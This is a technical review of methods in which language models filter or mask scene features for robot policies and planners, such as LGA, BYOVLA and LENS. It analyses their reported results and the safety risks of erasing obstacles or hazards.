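A real robot's system has to turn the scene into text without a simulator's help. Peng and colleagues tested LGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, which had to bring a piece of fruit to a person and throw away a drink. One model outlined the objects in the camera image and another named them. The researchers report that after one demonstration of each task, Spot completed both consistently with new objects and distractors, but they give no success counts. They attribute most of the failures to poor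 captions for objects the system had found.

When a captioning model names the objects, the filter can fail even if GPT-4 judges correctly. If the captioning model calls a water bottle a "cylinder", GPT-4 may reasonably decide that a cylinder is not a drink, and the bottle disappears from the mask. If the captions are right for 90% of relevant objects, GPT-4 keeps 95% of those, and a wrong caption always leads to removal, the filter misses 14.5% of relevant objects. Testing GPT-4 on correct object names, as in the simulator, would measure only GPT-4's own 5% error rate.

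A wrong caption was especially harmful in this setup because the policy predicted the whole sequence of actions from the first image, so an object missing from that image stayed missing for the rest of the attempt.

### Features that are hard to put into words

LGA can keep a feature only if it has a name. Peng and colleagues note that relative position is hard to express as a named feature, and that LGA covers only what is visible in a single scene. A mask can show a cup and a laptop, but the instruction "don't carry the cup over the laptop" concerns the distance between them along the whole path.

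*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with ALGAE, a method that learns a reward function instead of a mask. The robot starts with one feature, the distance to its goal, and plans the best path it can. GPT-4o compares that path with a person's demonstration, names one feature that could explain the difference, and writes code to compute it. The robot then learns how much weight to give the feature and plans again. The process repeats until the robot's path matches the demonstration closely enough.

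On a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup, ALGAE recovered preferences about the cup's height, its tilt and its distance from a laptop. The researchers scored paths from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). With a new goal position, ALGAE scored 0.90 on the laptop preference, compared with 0.53 when GPT-4o listed all the relevant features at once, without a demonstration to compare. Those lists tended to include many irrelevant features. ALGAE had almost no advantage (0.53 against 0.50) in keeping the cup away from a person when that person moved. Its stopping rule also relied on the true features, which a real robot would not have. Peng, Li and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only where the language model's expectations agree with what the user wants.

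Other methods learn what is relevant directly from people instead of relying on a language model's expectations. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) lets a teacher stick small printed markers on important objects and mention others aloud while demonstrating. In the study, placing the markers for a coffee-making task took less than 15 seconds. The system hides everything else in the training images, then trains a second network to extract the same features from the full images, so the finished robot needs no mask. *GABRIL* (2025) similarly uses the demonstrator's gaze during training, and people can look at things they would find hard to describe.

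The demonstrations alone can also indicate what matters. *TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) trains a mask together with the policy, and the mask keeps a feature only if it helps predict the expert's actions. The abstract reports an improvement of at least 30% over other methods in changed environments, but the introduction gives about 9% for changed conditions, so the size of the gain is unclear. This approach avoids a language model's biases but depends heavily on what the demonstrations contain. If no demonstration includes a hazard, nothing trains the mask to keep it, whereas a language model might recognize the hazard from general knowledge.

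*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) applies learned abstractions to language-model agents, using a genetic search to find a separate one for each family of tasks in two text-based simulations. It again measures average success, testing whether the agent performs as well while reading fewer tokens.

### Preferences the user never stated

Users sometimes don't mention a feature even though it is easy to name. Someone who asks a robot to throw away a can may also want it to avoid electronics on the floor. LGA selects features based on the command, so it would keep the can and the bin in the robot's input but remove a laptop in the robot's path.

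*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) infers such preferences from the user's behavior. Suppose the user guides the robot straight across a shirt on the floor but around a drill. LGA produces the same abstraction for both scenes, so the command cannot explain why the paths differ. When the system finds such a pair, it tells GPT-4 which objects the scenes share, which objects differ, and that the user took a different path. GPT-4 proposes possible preferences, such as avoiding electronics, with confidence scores that sum to 1. The system adds the most likely preference to its question about which features are relevant, and a laptop can then appear in the mask even though no demonstration contained one. On a real Spot robot, a policy that had seen only the drill learned to avoid a laptop. Most failures again came from captions.

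If GPT-4 is unsure, the system asks the user. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the confidence in preference i. The system asks when the entropy is 1.0 or more. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of about 0.33, so it goes ahead without asking. Five preferences at 0.2 each give 1.61, so it asks. The researchers chose the threshold after looking at the entropies in their own test tasks.

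This check cannot catch a mistake when the model is confident in its answer. If GPT-4 assigned 0.9 to "avoid power tools" after seeing the drill, the system would not ask the user, and the laptop would stay hidden. The method also needs a pair of demonstrations in which the preference changed what the user did. If the user never encountered an electronic device while teaching the robot, the demonstrations would not show that the user wanted to avoid one.

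In nine simulated scenarios, the method generally did better than LGA and ordinary imitation, but the advantage was statistically significant in only four. Each policy was tested on only five scenes. Most people would also share the hidden preferences, such as picking ripe tomatoes or avoiding a hot stove, and these are the easiest kind for a language model to guess. In a footnote, Peng, Bobu and colleagues note that text from the internet is biased and does not represent people's preferences worldwide. A user with unusual preferences therefore depends more on the system asking about them.

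A separate study with 12 participants tested the questions asked of the user. Participants described their preference in a sentence in one condition and edited a list of features in the other. They rated writing the sentence as significantly less effort and less frustrating, with no significant difference in how well they thought the task had gone. Policies that used the stated preferences also succeeded more often than policies that LGA produced without human input. The researchers defined success by the lists that the same participants had edited, so a feature that a participant forgot would not count as an omission.

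### Soft and hard masks

LGA's masks are all hard, meaning that they remove whatever GPT-4 rejects. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a softer use of the same judgments. In its experiments, a robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a person, a laptop and a table. The arm learns by inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations to infer the reward the demonstrator is pursuing. The state is 19 numbers giving the gripper's position and rotation and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant (mⱼ = 1) or irrelevant (mⱼ = 0).

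A hard mask sets every irrelevant number to zero. The soft version leaves all the numbers in place and adds a penalty during training:

L = L_IRL + λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

L_IRL measures how poorly the reward function r explains the demonstrations, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to its jth number. The penalty, averaged over the training data, grows when the reward changes in response to a number that GPT-4o marked as irrelevant. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts.

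Suppose the instruction is "Stay away from the laptop" and GPT-4o wrongly marks one of the laptop's coordinates as irrelevant. With a hard mask, that coordinate is always zero, so the robot can't learn to use it from any number of demonstrations. With the soft penalty, a reward function that ignores the coordinate fits demonstrations of swerving around the laptop less well, so the demonstrations can outweigh GPT-4o's mistake if λ is not too large. The soft version also needs the mask only during training, so the trained reward function still receives the full state.

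In simulation, the researchers trained on 40 preferences and tested on 30 others, measuring how often the learned reward picked the better of two paths. Given correct masks, both versions beat a baseline that used language without masks. With GPT-4o's masks, the hard version did poorly, especially when there were many demonstrations, while the soft version still beat or matched the baseline. In this experiment, the language model's errors hurt the soft version less. Hwang and colleagues think the hard version failed because it removed useful numbers, but they did not test that explanation separately.

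A smaller experiment did measure the masks directly, using six preferences that were each about a single feature. Precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that really were relevant. Recall is the share of relevant numbers that the mask kept, so the miss rate is 1 minus recall.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ("Stay away from the laptop") | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0% |
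| Ambiguous ("Stay away") | 0.531 | 0.910 | 9.0% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 11.8% |

When the instruction was clear, GPT-4o missed no relevant numbers, and its only errors were including irrelevant ones. When the instruction was ambiguous, it missed about one relevant number in eleven, or 9%. In the blocked-path example, that miss rate would be acceptable if the penalty for hitting an obstacle were 20, but about four times too high if the penalty were 200.

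To clarify an instruction, GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path and inferred what the person was avoiding or approaching. Its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. Clarification considerably reduced false inclusions but not omissions, perhaps because a confident wrong guess, such as "Stay away from the table", leads GPT-4o to discard the laptop. The learned rewards still improved on new preferences, but the researchers trained them on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, which favors the method.

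Hwang and colleagues also tested the learned rewards with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts on a real robot arm. They measured regret, or how much worse the path chosen using the learned reward was than the best available path. Compared with the baseline, soft masking cut average regret by 59.4% with correct masks and by 44.8% with masks from GPT-4o.

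## Experiments in which clutter is erased from a robot's camera image

A filter for camera images must find an object's pixels and replace them with something else. Both steps can fail in ways that a mask over 19 numbers cannot. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups built such filters for robot arms and compared the arms' success with and without them. Most of these experiments measured task success in scenes where the erased objects did not affect which motion was correct. One study counted collisions in scenes with erased obstacles, and its system restored those obstacles before choosing a plan.

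### Listing what to remove or what to keep

Some filters list the objects to remove from the image, and others list the objects to keep. If there is a wine glass on the robot's table that neither the instruction nor the designer mentioned, the first kind of filter leaves it in the image and the second erases it with the rest of the background.

BYOVLA ("bring your own VLA"), the 2024 system by Hancock and colleagues, lists what to remove. GPT-4o names the irrelevant objects from the first camera image, the instruction and five worked examples, and a segmentation model then finds their pixels at every step. To decide whether to erase the object in region r, a sensitivity probe samples the policy's next actions K times with the original image and K times with the region blurred, and computes the average change in movement:

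Δ(r) = (1/KT) Σₖ Σₜ ‖xₖₜ − x̃ₖₜ‖

Here xₖₜ is the displacement the policy commands at step t of sample k with the original image, x̃ₖₜ is the same displacement with the blurred image, and T is the number of steps the policy predicts at a time. The system inpaints the object if Δ(r) is at least 2 millimeters. In one trial with five distractors, the system erased a towel, an orange and a donut, which exceeded the threshold, and left a knife and a cup.

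This probe keeps the number of edits small, but it does not protect an object that GPT-4o wrongly lists as irrelevant. A policy reacts strongly to the object it is about to grasp, and may also react to an obstacle it is steering around. If either were on the list, it would probably exceed the threshold and be erased, whereas an object the policy ignores would stay. Hancock and colleagues did not put a relevant object on the list to test this.

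The kitchen system of Song and colleagues also removes listed objects, but has no such probe. In *HSC-VLA* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a large vision-language model breaks a long task into subgoals and draws boxes around whatever is irrelevant to the current subgoal. A segmentation model turns the boxes into exact outlines, the system blacks out the areas inside them, and a tracker moves the mask along with the objects.

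Mirjalili and colleagues' system, one of those that list what to keep, finds the task's objects with a general object detector. Training data for such detectors rarely includes robot grippers, so GPT-4o identifies the gripper's fingers in an image with numbered regions. A segmentation model then tracks the gripper and objects from frame to frame.

*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu et al., 2025) gives a vision-language model a similar picture with every object numbered and asks which objects the instruction refers to. The model first does this for the camera at the robot's base, then finds the same objects in the wrist camera's view. The policy receives only the depth of the chosen objects, which shows their shape and position but not their color.

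Zhang and colleagues trained their own model to mark what to keep, using about 148,000 robot recordings that a program had labeled. The program tracked a grid of points through each video and discarded every point that moved by less than 5% of the image's size. The remaining points, which lay on the robot or on something it moved, served as examples of what to keep. The program also kept the places where those points ended up, so the policy could see where to put an object down.

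The researchers do not discuss a safety consequence of this labeling rule. If a demonstrator steered the arm around a vase, the vase never moved, so the program counted it as background. The model therefore learned from labels that left out obstacles the demonstrator had avoided. A vase would show up only if it happened to stand close to a point that the model marked for another reason.

### How much erasing helps

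The clearest gain comes from Song and colleagues' test, in which a simulated arm was told to "put spoon on towel" among 18 distractors that resemble a spoon. π0, a widely used VLA, succeeded in 43.0% of 200 episodes without the filter and in 77.5% with it, a far larger difference than chance would produce. The simulator supplied a perfect outline of the robot.

Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of masks from that of the suggested paths in a simulated cube-stacking task:

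| What the policy received | Success |
|---|---|
| full image | 33.5% |
| full image with a path drawn on it | 52.8% |
| masked image | 65.6% |
| masked image with a path | 73.6% |

The scene held three cubes and the instruction named two of them, so a correct mask removed the third. Part of the gain may therefore come from the mask showing the policy which cubes the instruction named, rather than from a less distracting image. The unfiltered policy often stacked the cubes in the wrong order, which a mask alone cannot correct.

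Vo and colleagues report an even larger difference on a real arm. With four distractors around the target, π0 succeeded in 5% of trials with the full image and 85% with the filter. Both versions had trained only on scenes with a single object, so a policy trained on crowded tables would probably gain less from the filter. With no distractors, every policy in the study succeeded at least 80% of the time.

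In one test from the same study, filtering made a robot more cautious. The researchers put one object on the table and asked for a different one, so the right response was to do nothing. Unfiltered policies usually grasped the wrong object, and even the best of them held back in only about 40% of trials. The filtered policies held back in about 95%, because the filter had erased the only object they could grasp. The robot would also stand still if the filter mistakenly erased the requested object. That failure is harmless compared with erasing an obstacle, because the robot would then move and could hit it.

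Hancock and colleagues ran fewer trials on real hardware. The VLA Octo put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials on a clean counter. Distractors cut its success by 40%, and the filter restored it to the original level over 30 trials. For a second VLA, OpenVLA, the filter raised success by 20 to 25% over 15 trials, or three or four more successes. In those trials, GPT-4o often failed to list the pot lids on the stove, a false inclusion that may explain why success stayed below the clean-counter level.

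### When erasing lowers success

On Song and colleagues' carrot task, the policies consistently did worse with the filter than without it, and inpainting artifacts may not be the only reason. Without the filter, the policies did slightly better with a moderate number of objects on the table than with none. The researchers suggest that the policies had trained on busy scenes and used surrounding objects as landmarks, but they tested neither this explanation nor the one about artifacts.

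The filter also slightly lowered the robot's success rate when the scene held one distractor of the same kind as the target, such as a spoon of another color. Success fell from 80% to 78% for "put green spoon on towel" and from 74% to 69% for "put spoon with green handle on towel". With 200 episodes per condition, a difference of five points arises by chance about a quarter of the time, so these two results are weak evidence of harm. With four such distractors, the filter raised success on the second instruction from 57% to 73%.

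The robot's success rate depends heavily on what the filter puts in place of an erased object. When Song and colleagues filled the holes with the image's average color instead of a generated tabletop, success with 18 distractors dropped from 77.5% to 56.5%. They attribute this to the sharp, unnatural edges of the colored patches. Success fell from 77.5% to 73.0% when they stopped pasting the robot's own pixels over the finished image. Without that step, painted patches sometimes covered the arm, but the drop is small enough to be chance.

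Removing more objects can also be worse than removing fewer. Hancock and colleagues tested a version of their system that had no sensitivity probe and erased everything GPT-4o had labeled irrelevant. This version did not restore Octo's original success rate, although the version with the probe did. Octo's training images contained ordinary clutter, and the researchers think a scene with all of it painted out resembled those images less than one with a knife and a cup left in. For OpenVLA the two versions helped about equally, so the advantage of editing less may depend on the policy.

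Training on edited images does not always solve this. Mirjalili and colleagues trained a small policy to pick up a cube in simulation and tested it 100 times in the same scene. It succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary images. When both training and test images showed only the gripper and the cube on black, success fell to 15%. With a fixed colored grid in place of the black, it rose to 100%. They suggest that black masks discard useful visual cues, but the missing scenery cannot have caused the drop, because the grid contains nothing from the real scene either. A fixed pattern may give the policy reference points for judging where the cube is.

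When the filter was used on the real robot in an unchanged scene, the small policy kept its perfect score with the grid, while Octo dropped from five successes in ten to four and OpenVLA from six to four. These drops could be due to chance. In scenes with a new background or added objects, both VLAs failed every picking trial without the filter and succeeded in 40% with it. An operator whose robot always works at the same tidy bench would gain little from such a filter but would still be exposed to its errors.

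### When the filter erases the wrong thing

When Song and colleagues removed the scoring used to distinguish the spoon from similar objects, the robot's success rate with 18 distractors fell from 77.5% to 65.0%, a difference of 25 episodes in 200. The researchers say that the simpler version erased real targets from the image. The experiment therefore shows that these omissions reduce success, but the researchers did not count how often they happened or how many of the full system's 45 failures had the same cause.

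A detector that works in one laboratory can fail in another. Zhang and colleagues tested their own version of Mirjalili and colleagues' filter on a real arm in a cluttered kitchen scene, and it did not improve overall success for either of two policies. The filter often selected the wrong objects and almost never found the gripper. When the task was to put a pepper in a box, π0's score with partial credit fell from 0.50 to 0.05, although each score comes from only five trials.

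The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original method. Zhang and colleagues used the general detector for the gripper as well, whereas Mirjalili and colleagues used GPT-4o because such detectors are poor at finding grippers. Still, the results show how much a filter's safety depends on one component. A policy that can't see its own gripper has to locate it from joint sensors, if it has them.

Zhang and colleagues are among the few to score the masks themselves. On 1,000 images held back from training, the overlap between the model's mask and the automatic label, divided by their combined area, was about 0.69. This measure can't distinguish omissions from false inclusions. A mask scores 0.69 if it misses 31% of the relevant area and adds nothing, or if it covers all of the relevant area and adds another 45%. The labels also leave out stationary obstacles, so even a perfect score would not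 mean that the policy sees everything it should avoid.

Vo and colleagues found that when objects stand close together, their segmentation model may merge the target with its neighbor, so the policy receives both as one shape. Success also fell when the model chose objects in the wrist camera's view without reference to the base camera's, from 85% to 69% with four distractors and from 73% to 43% on instructions such as "place the left object in the bin".

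### Obstacles that the instruction does not mention

The instruction "put spoon on towel" does not mention the wine glass, but the arm should still go around it. Hancock and colleagues excluded this case by choosing distractors that did not affect the path the robot had to take. Song and colleagues report only whether the task succeeded, so a trial could count as a success even if the arm knocked over an erased cup on its way to the towel. Vo and colleagues leave obstacle avoidance to future work.

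*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that chooses between plans with a world model, a network that predicts the camera images each plan would lead to. Unfamiliar objects tend to warp or vanish in these predictions. If a pressure cooker fades out after a few predicted frames, a plan that would hit it looks safe.

The system uses this fading to decide which objects to erase. It predicts the result of one ordinary plan and uses GPT-4o to identify which objects have disappeared by the fifth frame. It erases those objects from the current image by inpainting, predicts the result of every plan from the cleaned image, and pastes the objects back into each predicted frame at the right depth. A gripper that would hit the pressure cooker now appears to pass through it, and a vision-language model rejects the plan.

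In ten trials on a real arm, successes rose from two to seven and collisions fell from four to one. All the erased objects were stationary, and ten trials are too few to estimate a collision rate reliably. The study did not test erasing the objects without restoring them, so it does not show how many collisions the restoration prevented. The design still avoids the main danger of erasing objects, because it restores the obstacles for the part of the system that checks safety.

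### Masks that go out of date

All of these systems save time by reusing earlier work, so their filters can become outdated. Song and colleagues list their reuse of the first frame's background as a limitation. Liao and colleagues treat one edited image as valid for a whole short task. Zhang and colleagues ask their model for new windows every 25 steps on one robot and every 32 on the other. Between requests, the policy plans and carries out several short sequences of actions with the same mask.

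Liu and colleagues tested directly what an outdated mask costs. They compared a mask that the system computes once, a mask that it keeps updating, and no mask at all:

| Task | No mask | Fixed mask | Updated mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a bottle upright, little clutter | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Set a bottle upright, dense clutter | 56% | 69% | 80% |
| Collect several bowls in one place | 40% | 10% | 72% |

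Even a fixed mask helped with the bottle, but it lowered success when the robot had to collect bowls. The robot succeeded in 5 of 50 trials with the fixed mask and in 20 with no mask. Collecting bowls takes several moves, and each move changes the scene. A bowl that was irrelevant to the first move becomes the target of the second, but the fixed mask may still hide it. A filter that raises success on short tasks can thus sharply lower it on a longer task, and testing only short tasks would not reveal this.

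One remedy is to update the selection of objects more often. *CodeGraphVLP* (2026) describes a planner, written as program code, that selects the objects for the current subtask at every step and blacks out the rest. Vo and colleagues save time by reusing the wrist camera's selection until a new object appears or a selected one disappears. The selection updates only if the segmentation model detects the change, and the researchers had trained theirs on tabletop objects and the robot arm.

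### A hand in the erased area

None of these studies put a person's hand, or any other moving hazard, in an area the filter had erased. Hancock and colleagues, Mirjalili and colleagues and Vo and colleagues leave changing scenes to future work, and Chen and colleagues restrict their method to stationary objects. The robot's behavior in that situation must therefore be inferred from how the systems work.

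In the kitchen scene, someone reaches for the fork while the robot is moving toward the spoon. Song and colleagues' system painted over the fork in the first frame. When the hand arrives, the camera records it, but the system blends the stored picture of an empty table into the area inside the fork's old outline. The fingers disappear, while the forearm remains visible unless it crosses another erased patch. With 18 distractors, there are many such patches. The policy receives an image unlike anything in its training, and this continues in every later frame because the patches never change.

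An object the robot is carrying may disappear in the same way. The system pastes the robot's own pixels over the finished image, but Song and colleagues don't describe doing this for a spoon in the gripper. The spoon could vanish while it passes over the place where the fork was.

BYOVLA would probably leave the hand visible, because it locates the fork again at each step, and once the hand covers the fork, few fork pixels are left to erase. A system that lists what to keep would hide the hand anywhere outside the kept areas, not only over the fork. Choosing the objects again would not necessarily help, because a hand is not one of the objects needed for "put spoon on towel".

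| Filter | Unlisted object | After the first frame | Hand reaching for the fork (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues | visible | finds listed objects again at each step | mostly visible |
| Liu and colleagues | visible | moves the mask with the distractors | mostly visible if the tracking holds |
| Song and colleagues | visible outside old patches | reuses the painted patches | partly hidden until the episode ends |
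| Zhang and colleagues | hidden outside the windows | reuses the windows for 25 or 32 steps | hidden at least until the next query |
| Mirjalili and colleagues | hidden | tracks the kept objects | hidden |
| Vo and colleagues | hidden | tracks the kept objects | hidden |

A depth camera does not help if the filter also masks its data. Zhang and colleagues applied their masks to both the color image and the 3D point cloud, so if the filter had masked the hand, their 3D policy would have had no other view of it.

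The nearest experiment concerns a safety layer, which corrects the robot's actions and leaves its images alone. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, simulated an arm among obstacles and gave the safety layer either positions from the first frame only or positions updated at every step. In some episodes the obstacle moved to a new place within 1.5 seconds. Averaged over their four groups of tasks, the results were:

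| Safety layer | Collisions, still obstacle near target | Collisions, moving obstacle | Task success, moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.6% | 76.3% | 69.4% |
| positions from first frame | 17.8% | 70.8% | 63.5% |
| positions updated at every step | 23.6% | 26.9% | 69.1% |

When the safety layer used outdated obstacle positions, it prevented most collisions with a still obstacle but almost none with a moving one. Task success rates hardly reflect this difference. With a moving obstacle, the robot completed about as many tasks without a safety layer as with one that used updated positions, but it collided nearly three times as often. An image filter could fail just as badly around a moving hand while the task success rate stayed high.

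How much harm the erasing would add depends on whether the policy reacts to hazards it can see. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a newer VLA called π0.5 had a full view of a moving hazard and still disturbed it in 65.62% of episodes, while completing 62.93% of its tasks. Hiding hazards may change little for a policy that already ignores them, but it would cause more harm with one that has learned to stop for a hand. To measure that harm, researchers would have to run such a policy with and without the filter and count the contacts.

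Some designs reduce distraction without hiding anything from the robot. *TAG* (Zhou, Zhan et al., 2026) computes the policy's action for both the original image and a copy with an object erased, then uses the difference to strengthen that object's influence on the action. *StageCraft* (2026) proposes changing the scene before the policy starts, so the camera image remains accurate.

Another option is to filter only the policy's input and give a separate safety layer the raw sensor data. In *VLPSA* (2026), such a layer reads a map of the occupied space around the robot and corrects the policy's actions 150 times per second. The policy had trained only on unobstructed paths. In one continuous trial, the arm completed two pick-and-place tasks while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. Fast obstacles appear late in the map because it takes time to update, and even with an exact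 map the arm may be unable to move away quickly enough.

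## Experiments in which a model prunes the objects a planner or controller considers

A planner that works from a list of objects can ignore an object when choosing what to pick up and still count it when checking for collisions. An edited image doesn't allow this, because it either shows an object or hides it. Liao and colleagues connected their filter, LENS, to three kinds of robot software that treat ignored objects differently, so the same mistake has different consequences in each.

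### How LENS shortens the list

GPT-4o receives the task and a description of the scene. For the planner, the description lists each object's name, mass and position, and notes which objects are stacked on others. GPT-4o replies with groups of objects, such as [[tray, cup, bowl], [block 7], [block 12]]. The downstream system treats each group as one body, and a program prunes every object that isn't in a group. The planner or controller then runs on the pruned scene. If it fails, the program adds the previous selection and a failure message to the prompt, and GPT-4o chooses again from the current scene. This repeats until the planner or controller succeeds or reaches a fixed number of rounds. In the controller tests, a query took 1.76 seconds on average, which the researchers did not include in their run times.

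Grouping can introduce errors of its own. In the planner, a group must be stable enough to move as one piece, like a tray with a cup and a bowl on it. The group's shape includes all its members, but its mass is that of the tray alone. The planner therefore treats a loaded tray as no heavier than an empty one, which could matter for a robot near its lifting limit. For the controller, a group can be a loose pile. The system updates the pile's outline as it changes, but the controller does not predict how the pile will spread when the robot pushes it.

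### One omission in three systems

Suppose a wine glass stands between a block and the place where the block should go, and GPT-4o leaves the glass off its list.

The first system is a task and motion planner, which searches for a sequence of actions, such as picking and placing, together with the grasps and paths that make each action possible. This planner still treats a pruned object as a fixed obstacle, so it either plans a detour to carry the block around the glass or, if there is no way around, spends time searching and finds no plan. A failed search is apparent before the robot moves.

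The contact-based controller plans pushes by predicting which objects will touch and how they will slide, and each object adds variables and possible contacts to the calculation. If the glass is pruned, the controller treats its location as empty space and can plan a push straight through it. The VLA's input shows only painted background where the glass is, so the VLA has no information for steering around it.

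| System | What remains of the pruned glass | Likely effect of the omission | What starts a new query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | a fixed obstacle | a detour or no plan | no solution, or 120 seconds without one |
| Contact-based controller | nothing | a push into the glass | 250 control steps or an error code |
| VLA | painted background | a motion that ignores the glass | nothing |

Pruning in the planner adds a rule, "do not move these objects". Any plan the planner returns is still valid in the full scene, but it has fewer plans to choose from and may find none. Pruning in the controller removes rules about contact, so the controller can return motions that are not valid in the full scene, such as one that breaks a glass.

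This protects only against collisions with objects at their recorded positions. If the camera never detected the glass, or someone moved it after planning, the collision check is wrong too. The check also wouldn't stop a planner from carrying a dripping cup over a pruned laptop, since the two don't touch.

Designers also have to make sure that the motion planner, which computes paths, still has the information the filter removed. In *Task and Motion Planning in Hierarchical 3D Scene Graphs*, Ray, Bradley and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot that must reach one place while avoiding another. To save time, their top-level planner drops most places and uses a single "move" action between distant ones. A plan to move directly to the goal is formally valid because it never mentions the forbidden place, but the robot's path may still run through that place. They therefore bar the motion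 planner from routing through any forbidden place unless the action names it.

They also prove when dropping an item is safe. A place is redundant if every valid plan that uses it has a counterpart that doesn't use it and produces the same robot motion, and if no "for all" statement in the goal or the actions' conditions covers it. Removing a redundant place from a solvable problem leaves at least one solution, and every plan for the smaller problem is valid in the full one. The glass would not be redundant if the only good plan were to lift it out of the way first.

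### How much pruning helped

Liao and colleagues ran the planner for 50 episodes in each of three simulated scenes. In light clutter, it succeeded about as often with the filter as without. In heavy clutter, and in a scene with some targets stacked on a tray, the filtered planner did better because the unfiltered one often ran out of time working through irrelevant objects. They gave the unfiltered planner extra runs to match the filter's second attempt.

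The controller had to push a letter "G" to a target position among other letters. In simulation, it succeeded in 39 of 45 trials with the filter (87%) and 17 of 30 without it (57%). Each number of objects got five trials, but the controller was tested with nine numbers of objects when filtered and only six when unfiltered. The extra filtered trials were probably in more crowded scenes, since the unfiltered controller slows down sharply in clutter, and this makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the filter.

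GPT-4o did better than the simple distance rules the researchers tried, which kept only the three objects nearest the goal or only those within a set radius. In one planner scene, keeping the four nearest objects would have left out a block farther away that stood in the robot's way, but GPT-4o kept it.

The VLA test used LIBERO-Spatial, a benchmark in which the instruction identifies a bowl by its position, with more bowls added to the scenes. Across 100 episodes, success fell from 0.85 in the original scenes to 0.50 with the extra bowls, and the filter raised it to 0.69. GPT-4o received the true bounding box of every object from the simulator, and the program used the simulator's exact outlines to decide which pixels to paint over, so poor object detection can't explain the remaining gap of 16 points. GPT-4o's choices, inpainting artifacts and the policy itself all remain possible causes.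 GPT-4o made a false inclusion in one scene, where it kept a second possible goal because the instruction was ambiguous.

The real robot had no true boxes, so a detector, a segmentation model and an inpainting model did the work. The VLA had to put a toy fruit in a bowl, with ten trials per fruit:

| Fruit | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pear | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
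| Banana | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Apple | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

That makes 18 successes in 40 against 2 in 40, a far larger difference than chance would be likely to produce. The robot's 22 failures with the filter could have come from the filter or the policy, since the same robot wasn't tested without clutter. These experiments all measured task success or running time, but none counted how often GPT-4o pruned something important or how often the robot struck a pruned object.

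### Prompts that favor removal

The instructions to GPT-4o differ between the three systems. For the planner, the researchers tell it to include any clutter near a goal object and anything between the robot and the goal. For precise pushing, they allow at most four objects, and fewer as the target gets closer to its goal. If a push depends on five objects, GPT-4o can't give a correct answer within that limit.

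The prompt for the VLA on real hardware goes further. GPT-4o must list every movable object that isn't part of the task as a distractor. When in doubt about an object, it should list it unless the task description mentions it. Missing a single distractor counts as a failure. Under these rules, GPT-4o should list the wine glass for removal even if there is reason to think the glass matters, because the instruction "put the apple in the bowl" doesn't mention a glass.

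The prompts thus encourage GPT-4o to keep doubtful objects in the planner, where a wrong removal does little harm, and to drop them in the VLA, where a wrong removal is most dangerous. This has a practical basis, since extra objects confuse a VLA and each one sharply slows the controller. But the researchers tuned the prompts for success in scenes where collisions with distractors carried no separate penalty. A robot working around glass or people would need a different rule for doubtful cases.

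### What a new query can repair

On the real robot, the pushing controller reached 80% success after up to three rounds, whether it used pruning alone or pruning with grouping. The successes were spread over all three rounds. Liao and colleagues suggest that the first selection sometimes left out objects the robot needed to account for, and that later selections restored them.

This explanation is plausible, but a second round also gives the robot another attempt from a new starting position. A fair test would give a controller with a fixed selection the same number of attempts, as the researchers did for the unfiltered planner in simulation. The failure messages also provide little guidance for a correction. For the controller, the message contains only the previous selection and a statement that it was not solvable. For the planner, it is a request for a larger set. Neither message identifies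 the missing object, and the researchers list this lack of explicit causes as a limitation.

The larger problem is that the model is queried again only after a failure, so the cycle never repairs an omission that lets the task succeed. Suppose GPT-4o leaves out something important in 20% of tasks, half of these omissions block the task, and each new query repairs half of the blocking ones. After two new queries, blocking omissions fall from 10% of tasks to 2.5%, which raises the success rate. Non-blocking omissions still affect 10% of tasks and now make up 80% of the remaining omissions. Repeated queries can therefore make a filter look much safer while leaving its most harmful errors in place.

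The planner can also fail and try again before the robot moves. The controller's 250 steps are real pushes, so the robot may already have knocked the glass to the floor by the time GPT-4o can select objects again. Liao and colleagues note that simulating a selection before execution could catch some errors, but takes too much computation for some controllers.

### Adding objects back until a plan works

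An earlier method, described in *Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020), also checks each plan against the full scene. A small neural network is trained to score how likely each object is to be needed, from just above 0 to 1. In round N, the planner receives only the objects named in the goal and those that score at least γᴺ, where γ is a number below 1. If a plan fails this check, the next round lowers the threshold and includes more objects.

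In their example, a robot must put block B on block D, but block A sits on top of B. With γ = 0.95, the first round includes only B and D, and the plan fails because it ignores A. The second round lowers the threshold to about 0.90 and adds A, and the planner finds a plan that works. Block C is irrelevant and scores 0.03, so it would enter only in round 69, if all earlier plans had failed. The program skips rounds in which the set doesn't change, so it never runs the planner more times than there are objects.

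The program checks each plan against the original problem, including the objects it left out. Silver and colleagues describe two kinds of omission that this procedure catches. If a key is missing, the planner can't find a way through the locked door. If an obstacle is missing, the planner finds a path, but the check rejects it. In LENS, every system except the VLA has an equivalent of the first test. Only the planner has an equivalent of the second, because it checks for collisions.

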